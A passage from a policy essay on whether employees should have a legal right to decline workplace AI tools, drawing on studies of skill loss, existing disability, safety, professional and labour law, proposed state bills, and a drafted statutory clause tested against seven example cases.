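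AI tools can extend work into people's free time, even though no one has to carry them home. Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, followed a technology company of about 200 people for eight months. They reported in Harvard Business Review in February 2026 that staff with AI took on more tasks and worked during lunch breaks and in the evenings, although the company had not ordered anyone to use AI. This harm comes from workload rather than surveillance, so a rule modelled on the implant laws would not address it.

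AI tools look most like the technology in the older laws in the data they collect, and in one respect they look worse. Body-linked technology collected data that workers could not change. A chip gives the employer a number, but a chatbot log can show that an accountant of 20 years had to ask what a basic term meant, or that someone asked for help wording a request for sick leave. Workers would once have kept such things to themselves or asked a friend. An American employer can generally read what staff type into a system it owns.

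The last row of the table poses the biggest problem for a ban. An employer that gives up implants can use badges to let the same people through the same doors. But if it gives up a coding assistant, the software it gets may be different or arrive later. The older laws could forbid a technology outright because work went on much as before without it.

### What a tool might take from a worker

Supporters of a law on AI tools can concede the point about bodies and argue from three other harms: loss of skill, the use of people's work to train AI, and being blamed for the machine's mistakes.

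The evidence on skill is the most striking. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The doctors found at least one growth that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of about 60 per 1,000 patients after only a few months with the tool. The study was not a randomised trial, and the doctors' workload also rose, so AI may not explain the whole fall.

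Learners may be affected too. In a randomised experiment that the AI company Anthropic published in January 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin asked 52 mostly junior programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who had an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for those without one. The result is easier to trust because it runs against Anthropic's commercial interest. People who asked the assistant for explanations did better than those who just had it write the code. A mandate that counts how often staff use AI doesn't distinguish between these uses, and it may push people towards having the assistant write the code for them.

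If skills fade in this way, using a tool is harder to reverse than it looks. An employee can close the program at any time, but after two years of using it, they may be much worse at doing the work by hand.

The second harm is that workers may be training a system that could replace them. Their corrections show an AI system how an expert does the job, and companies pay well for that. In October 2025 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to build financial models that would help train its AI. A banker whose employer collects the same material from ordinary work gets no extra pay for it. The leading AI companies promise business customers not to train on their data by default, so the employer is more likely to be the one using this material. Employers have also long owned what their staff produce, which weakens the case for a new right.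 Screenwriters, for example, had to bargain even for notice when a studio licenses their scripts.

Supporters have a better argument when it comes to responsibility for errors. In July 2025 a federal judge in Alabama, Anna Manasco, found that a lawyer at Butler Snow had put citations invented by ChatGPT into court filings. She reprimanded three of the firm's lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar. She did not punish the firm, which had told its lawyers not to use such tools without approval. That outcome seems fair, but it would seem much less fair if the firm had graded its lawyers on how often they used the tool and left them too little time to check what it wrote.

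### Why a chatbot is still closer to a spreadsheet

Sceptics can answer that each of these harms has long been part of ordinary work. People who use satellite navigation get worse at finding their way, and a company that buys new accounting software expects its clerks to forget the old method. No state gives clerks a right to keep their skills. A legislature could protect people from a machine that reads their pulse without taking a view on how to run a business, but it would need such a view to decide which skills an employer must preserve.

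The evidence on skill is also mixed. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that gave them an AI assistant. Agents resolved about 15% more problems an hour on average, and newcomers gained most. During outages, agents who had used the assistant still worked faster than they had before getting it, so they seem to have learned from its suggestions. The Polish doctors may have relied on the software to look for them, whereas the support agents had to read each suggestion and decide whether to send it.

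Customers and patients also have an interest in whether workers use AI tools, whereas only the employer loses anything when a worker turns down a microchip implant. A 2024 review of 44 randomised trials in Annals of Internal Medicine found that doctors detected a precancerous growth in about 45% of patients with AI and about 37% without it. If those figures hold, a doctor who exercised a right to refuse the tool would detect a growth in about 80 fewer patients per 1,000. That is more than the drop of 60 per 1,000 among the Polish doctors when they worked without AI, though the two studies are not directly comparable.

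Supporters can reply that these arguments favor the tool but don't justify pressure, since most doctors will want AI if it finds more growths. This reply is weaker than it was for implants, because a hospital has a good reason to insist that the last reluctant doctor use AI, while no employer had a comparable reason to insist on a chip.

On the whole, the sceptics have the stronger case about the tool itself. The harms that supporters cite are real, but each has a narrower remedy than a right to refuse. A hospital can schedule some examinations without AI so that doctors stay in practice. A contract can keep employees' prompts out of training data. California already requires employers to cover losses that staff suffer by following instructions, although this would not protect a lawyer from discipline by the state bar. The supporters' case is much stronger for the logs, because they resemble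 the data covered by the older laws and an employer can usually judge the work without them.

### What a worker who refuses can rely on now

Without a law specifically about refusing AI tools, a worker who refuses has to rely on a rule that legislators or judges made for another purpose. Workers have succeeded on religious grounds at least twice, David Durman at the University of Kentucky and Erin Maus at a tech company, both in 2026. Few workers have tried the other grounds.

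**Disability.** The Americans with Disabilities Act requires an employer with at least 15 employees to make reasonable adjustments for a worker's disability, unless that would cause undue hardship. A blind programmer whose screen reader can't handle the company's coding assistant has a good claim. But the employer may choose among adjustments that work, so the programmer might get a more accessible assistant rather than permission to work without one. No one is known to have won an exemption from an AI tool this way.

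The closest recent case involves AI used to assess a worker. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf employee of the software company Intuit who had sought a promotion. According to the complaint, Intuit refused the employee's request for human captioning in an automated video interview, and the feedback afterwards included advice to practise "active listening". Intuit denied the allegations. The complaint relies on the same duty to adjust that a worker would need to invoke to refuse a chatbot. A broad ban on AI tools could hurt some disabled workers, such as people with dyslexia who write more easily with a chatbot.

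Federal safety rules protect a worker who refuses a task in good faith because it poses a real danger of death or serious injury, if there is no time to call an inspector and the employer won't fix the problem. The danger has to be to the worker, so the rule doesn't cover a nurse who thinks an AI system has recommended the wrong dose for a patient. No one appears to have used the rule to refuse an AI tool, and it's hard to see how an office worker could.

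**Professional duty.** The nurse would do better to rely on professional standards. In many states, a worker can sue if an employer dismisses them for refusing to do something that clearly violates public policy, and some courts count professional codes as a source of that policy. These claims are hard to win, as the leading case shows. In Pierce v. Ortho Pharmaceutical (1980), a doctor objected to working on a medicine that contained saccharin, which some people then suspected of causing cancer. New Jersey's Supreme Court accepted that a professional code could support such a claim, but the doctor lost because reasonable physicians could disagree on the issue.

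Most objections to AI tools would probably fail for the same reason. Under the American Bar Association's 2024 opinion on generative AI, lawyers should check the AI's output and protect clients' secrets, but they don't have to avoid using AI. A lawyer could therefore refuse to file a brief without checking the citations, or to paste a client's secrets into a public chatbot. Refusing to use an approved tool at all would be much harder to defend. No professional seems to have won a reported case on this ground in 2025 or 2026 after refusing AI, though the Alabama lawyers' punishment would be useful evidence for anyone who tried.

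Federal labour law protects group protest by employees whatever their beliefs, health or profession, but it doesn't cover supervisors. In November 2025 more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter criticising the speed of the company's AI plans and asking for non-managers to have a say in how it uses AI. They signed anonymously, which suggests they had little faith in the law's protection.

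The law also protects only some kinds of protest. Colleagues may sign a petition or walk out together. But if they stay at their desks, accept their full pay and refuse only the work that involves AI, the labour board may treat this as a partial strike, and the employer can then discipline them. The Law360 journalists who petitioned against their newsroom's bias checker were protected. They might have lost that protection if they had kept filing stories but jointly refused to run them through the tool.

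## A rule against pressured AI use, drafted and tested on cases

The implant laws suggest a simple way to word a right to refuse AI tools. If "use an AI system" replaced the implant wording, the main sentence of the Washington State Legislature's act would read: "An employer may not request, require, or coerce any employee to use an AI system for any reason."

That would forbid a lot of ordinary instructions, because legislators tend to define AI broadly. The Connecticut General Assembly's *sSB1484 / File No. 546* (2025) counts as AI any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to produce content, predictions, decisions or recommendations. Spam filters and many spellcheckers fit that description. A manager who asked a clerk to run the spellchecker before sending a letter would break the law, and the clerk could sue.

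The words "for any reason" allow no exceptions, even for safety. Washington's act also counts job applicants as employees, so a company could not advertise for someone to test chatbots. The original sentence can be this strict because few jobs involve having a chip, and the legislature needed to exempt little more than medical devices.

Oklahoma's SB 1656 (2026) was broader still. It would have given people the right to refuse any "vaccine, medication, microchip, external tracker, or other manufactured product", as quoted by LexisNexis. Public bodies and private companies could not have made a job, a school place or a purchase depend on accepting one. Read literally, the bill would have let a roofer refuse a safety harness and keep the job. It might not have covered a chatbot, but someone who objected to one could have refused the laptop it runs on.

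SB 1656 had not become law by mid-April, and there is no sign that it passed later. Oklahoma's legislature has to adjourn by the end of May, and pending bills lapse after the second year of its two-year term, so the bill almost certainly died. A narrower Oklahoma bill on refusing medical treatment, SB 1560, went to the Senate's rules committee on 3 February and had no recorded vote, according to PolicyRisk's *OK SB1560 2026* (2026).

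### Who has proposed a right to decline AI?

Most of the proposals closest to a rule against pressured AI use would protect a professional who disagrees with an AI system's output, but not a worker who would rather not use the system at all.

California's AB 2575 got furthest. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, it would have banned retaliation against health workers "based solely on" their overriding, or relying on, software that helps with clinical decisions. It would also have stopped a hospital or software company from escaping liability by blaming a nurse for failing to override the software. Unions backed the bill, and National Nurses United quoted its author, Liz Ortega: "Most Californians want their nurse—not a robot—making the final call." The legislature passed it, but Governor Newsom vetoed it on 30 September 2026, the day he signed the three workplace laws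 on surveillance and automated decisions. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026) points out that he signed another bill that leaves professional judgment with the clinician. California clinicians are therefore supposed to use their own judgment, but without the protection AB 2575 would have given them for disagreeing with the software.

The word "solely" would have weakened AB 2575 anyway. A hospital that disciplined a nurse both for overriding the software and for arriving late twice could have said the override was not the only reason.

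Connecticut's bill was narrower. It protected an employee who refused to carry out an AI system's decision, but only if the employee met three conditions:

1. The job required a state licence or certificate, and the employee used independent judgment under it.
2. The employee reasonably believed that the decision might be discriminatory, and had told the employer so.
3. The employee reasonably believed there was too little time to correct the problem before someone had to decide.

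A nurse managing a ward might have used this to refuse to follow software's recommendation to dismiss a colleague. An insurance clerk who disliked drafting letters with a chatbot would have met none of the conditions. The bill's last recorded step was a favourable committee report on 6 May 2025, according to LegiPlex's *Connecticut Senate Bill SB01484* (2025).

Senator Edward Markey introduced the Right to Override Act for health professionals on 9 October 2025, and it has not advanced since. According to Congress.wiki's *Right to Override Act* (2025), the bill's remedies include statutory damages, and it limits the sharing of data that would identify who overrode the software.

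Australia's union federation, the ACTU, has gone further in one respect. Its policy for its 2024 congress called for workers in some fields, such as medical decision-making, to have the right to reject AI completely "in the public interest" (ACTU 2023). That reason is mainly about protecting patients, so it would not extend to many office jobs. The federation has since asked for enforceable agreements between employers and staff on job security, retraining and privacy (ACTU, *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI*).

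American unions have mostly asked for other things. New Jersey's union federation is campaigning for a bill that would limit AI surveillance and productivity quotas and keep humans in charge of hiring and firing. On its campaign site, FAIR Act NJ (2026), the federation claims that nearly a third of employed New Jerseyans are required to use AI at work, about five times the national share in the Founder Reports survey. The protections listed there do not include a right to decline to use AI.

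Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) describes a New York bill that would let residents opt out of an automated system and deal with a human instead. That would help people the system makes decisions about, but probably not workers whose employers want them to use one. The closest thing to a general right for workers to opt out seems to come from codingutopia's essay *The Right Against AI*, which presents it as a "somewhat radical thought experiment".

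### Four choices for a narrower rule

A legislature would first have to decide which systems the rule covers. Connecticut's 2025 bill started from a broad definition and then excluded software for narrow procedural tasks. Colorado's 2024 AI law lists many products that it normally doesn't treat as high-risk, including calculators, spreadsheets and spellcheckers. Such lists need regular updating, and a spellchecker that now offers to rewrite the whole paragraph is hard to classify. Connecticut's 2026 law covers technology whose output is a substantial factor in an employment decision, according to Brightmine's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law*. That includes software that ranks staff but not the AI assistant they use for writing.

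A New York bill on warning labels, which passed both chambers by March 2026, comes closer. Workplace Privacy Report's *AI in the Empire State* (2026) quotes the bill's definition of generative AI as models that are "self-supervised" and that imitate their input data to produce text, images, audio and the like. "Self-supervised" describes how a company trained the model, which a worker can't check, so the clause below keeps the part about what the software produces. The clause covers agents, because they work by generating text or code even when the user sees only the result. It leaves out software that only detects or scores things, such as the AI that looks for bowel growths.

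The rule's verbs determine how much pressure it covers. Using only "require", as Wisconsin does, would miss pressure applied through ratings and promotions. Including "request" and "suggest" probably helped the polygraph ban work, but here it would stop managers from recommending a useful tool. With "coerce", the worker would have to prove a threat. Like Arkansas's law and the polygraph law, the clause also forbids employers to penalise people who decline. It limits data use too, as the federal genetic law does. Workers suing under that law struggled to prove what an employer knew, so the clause bars employers from even giving usage records to the people who set pay and ratings.

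Exceptions can easily defeat a rule's purpose, as the safety exemption in California's new ban on emotion-reading AI may do. The draft clause has two exceptions, both limited to usage records.

The clause takes its fixed-sum remedy from the Illinois biometric law, which people used because of that remedy, but applies the sum once per worker per year. It also adapts the shifted burden of proof in California's SB 947, which is untested because that law has not taken effect.

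The result is an illustration, not a bill before any legislature:

1. "Generative AI" means software that has learned from examples to produce new text, code, images, audio or video. A tool is optional unless the employer has told staff in writing which tasks they must do with it.
2. An employer may not dismiss, discipline or demote an employee, lower their rating, or withhold a raise or promotion, wholly or partly because they declined to use an optional generative AI tool.
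3. An employer may not set a target that a competent employee could not reasonably meet without an optional generative AI tool.
4. An employer may not use records of whether or how often someone used generative AI to decide their pay, rating, promotion or dismissal, or give those records to anyone who makes such decisions.
5. Paragraph 4 does not apply where a law requires the person to use the tool, or where the written job offer made working with generative AI the main task.
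6. An employee may sue for $1,000 or their actual loss, whichever is greater, plus lawyers' fees. The employer owes the $1,000 at most once per employee per year. If it penalised someone within six months of their declining an optional tool, it must prove that the refusal played no part. Employees cannot sign these rights away.

### Seven cases

| Case | Does the clause apply? | What must the worker prove? | How could the employer avoid it? |
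|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer loses a job for refusing a coding assistant | Only if the assistant was optional | A refusal, then dismissal within six months | Require the tool in writing |
| Managers see a dashboard of each person's chatbot use | Yes | That whoever rates them received their figures | Give managers team totals |
| Staff can meet a quota only with AI | Yes, if the tool is optional | That competent people can't meet it unaided | Require the tool, or rank staff against each other |
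| The company pays a bonus for using AI | Yes, if it depends on individual use | That the bonus was based on a record of use | Pay whole teams, or pay for results |
| An AI note-taker records every meeting | Not for people who merely attend | Nothing in the clause would help them | It would not need to |
| A regulation requires an AI safety check | No | That the regulation doesn't actually require AI | Cite a rule that requires a check of some other kind |
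| A company advertises a job as AI work | Mostly not | That AI was not the main task in the offer | Describe ordinary jobs as AI work |

The clause is weakest in the engineer's case. Coinbase's engineers had an order and a deadline, so if the order was in writing and named the tasks, their dismissals would have been lawful. The clause would protect an engineer whose manager called the assistant optional and then dismissed them for not using it. The company could prevent the next such claim by sending one email that orders engineers to use the assistant and names the tasks.

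The email would have to name the tasks, so a memo like Shopify's, which makes AI a baseline expectation for everyone, might leave every tool legally optional. The clause would matter most where employers expect staff to use AI but don't formally require it, since they would have to either order it openly or stop penalising people who decline. Some employers might hesitate to issue a formal order because it could put off recruits.

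A legislature could protect the engineer by deleting the word "optional" throughout, but then a hospital could not require its last reluctant doctor to use a drafting tool shown to prevent mistakes. Without that change, the engineer would have to rely on existing law. *The Pope's AI Warning Could Help Workers Seek Religious Exemptions* (Gil, 2026) reports that Erin Maus asked for a religious exemption in April 2026, citing environmental and ethical concerns, and now writes and reviews code by hand. A union contract could also help, but unions represent only 4.4% of US workers in computer occupations, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026).

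The clause works much better on the dashboard. The worker only has to show that the manager received the figures, and the dashboard's access records should settle that. The clause applies even if the tool is optional and the figures changed no one's rating. A company that showed 500 people's figures to their managers could owe $500,000 a year. It could still use the logs for billing and security. Managers could also still ask in a review how someone had used AI, which would bring back some of the pressure.

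The clause would need an exemption for small firms, perhaps those with fewer than 15 employees, as in the federal genetic law. This is because in an office of six, the owner sets everyone's pay and also opens the software bill, which may list each person's use.

Quotas are harder to judge. A New York bill on food delivery, also listed in Steptoe's tracker, offers a partial model. It would stop platforms from requiring or rewarding delivery times that workers could not reasonably meet while obeying traffic and safety rules. A court can compare a delivery time with a speed limit, but office work has no such reference point. Suppose claims handlers averaged 20 claims a day before the AI arrived, and the fastest quarter managed at least 24. A quota of 30 would probably break the rule. Most unaided handlers would also miss a quota of 24, but the company could say that competent ones had met it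 before.

Evidence of what people can do without AI will also become scarce. Five years after a company adopts AI, it may have no recent figures for anyone working unaided, and newer staff may never have done the job that way. This part of the clause would be easiest to enforce if a legislature passed it soon.

An employer could also drop the quota and reward the most productive 20% of staff. AI users would probably fill most of those places, but there would be no AI-use target for anyone to challenge. Employers made a similar shift after the polygraph ban, turning to methods it didn't cover. The clause can't do much to prevent this without regulating how companies reward good work.

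The bonus falls under the rule on records, because a company can't pay people for using AI without some record of who used it. A signed statement from each employee would count as a record. Oklahoma's SB 1560 addressed pay more directly. MAHA Action, which campaigned for the bill, says it would have prohibited "differential pay" based on whether someone had accepted a medical intervention. A similar ban for AI would be simpler to explain, but it might also prohibit paying an engineer more for being unusually good with the tools.

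Team bonuses are the most worrying way around the clause. Suppose a team of ten shares $5,000 if at least nine of them use the assistant every week. One person can decline without affecting the bonus, but a second refusal costs each colleague $500. No manager would need to see an individual's figures, because the team would soon work out who was responsible. The employer would be leaving colleagues to apply the pressure, and the clause doesn't cover colleagues.

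For most people in a meeting, an AI note-taker is closer to monitoring than to a tool they use. The clause would let someone decline only if the employer expected them to switch it on and its use was optional. A monitoring law would suit the other attendees better. Connecticut already requires employers to give written notice of electronic monitoring, with fines of up to $500 for a first offence and $3,000 for a third. Its 2025 bill would also have prohibited monitoring people who were not doing work tasks, which might have covered a note-taker that recorded the conversation before a meeting began.

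What happens to the recordings later may matter more than the recording itself. Spirit Airlines, which collapsed in 2026, sold employee records, Microsoft Teams messages and millions of emails to Google for $10 million, according to *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026). A judge approved the sale in November, after the flight attendants' union obtained a promise to anonymise the data. Lawmakers in Washington State are now promoting a bill that would bar such sales even when the company has removed people's names.

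Regulations can require AI that the clause doesn't cover. For example, new lorries sold in the European Union must have a system that warns drowsy drivers, which falls outside the clause because it doesn't generate text or images. If a regulator required hospitals to have a language model check every prescription, the clause's exception would let a hospital keep records of who had run the check. To use the exception, the hospital should have to cite a rule that specifically requires AI, because many regulations require a safety check without specifying how to do it.

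A pharmacist who runs that check may still think its answer is wrong. The clause protects people who decline an optional tool, so it wouldn't help a pharmacist who used a required tool and then overrode it. AB 2575 might have protected that pharmacist, and a legislature could add its protection to this rule, leaving out the word "solely".

In the last case, a company hires someone to write prompts and grade a chatbot's answers. Counting that person's AI use measures their work, so the exception lets the company use the count to set pay. Unlike Washington's act, the clause covers only people who already have the job, so employers may still prefer applicants who are good with AI.

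Employers might add "works with AI" to every job offer, as Illinois employers added a release to the hiring papers. The clause tries to prevent this by requiring AI to be the job's main task. An accountant whose offer mentioned a chatbot in one line could show that the main task was accounting, and the company would then have to keep the usage records from the accountant's manager. Someone hired before these tools existed would have an even easier case, because the offer could not have mentioned them.
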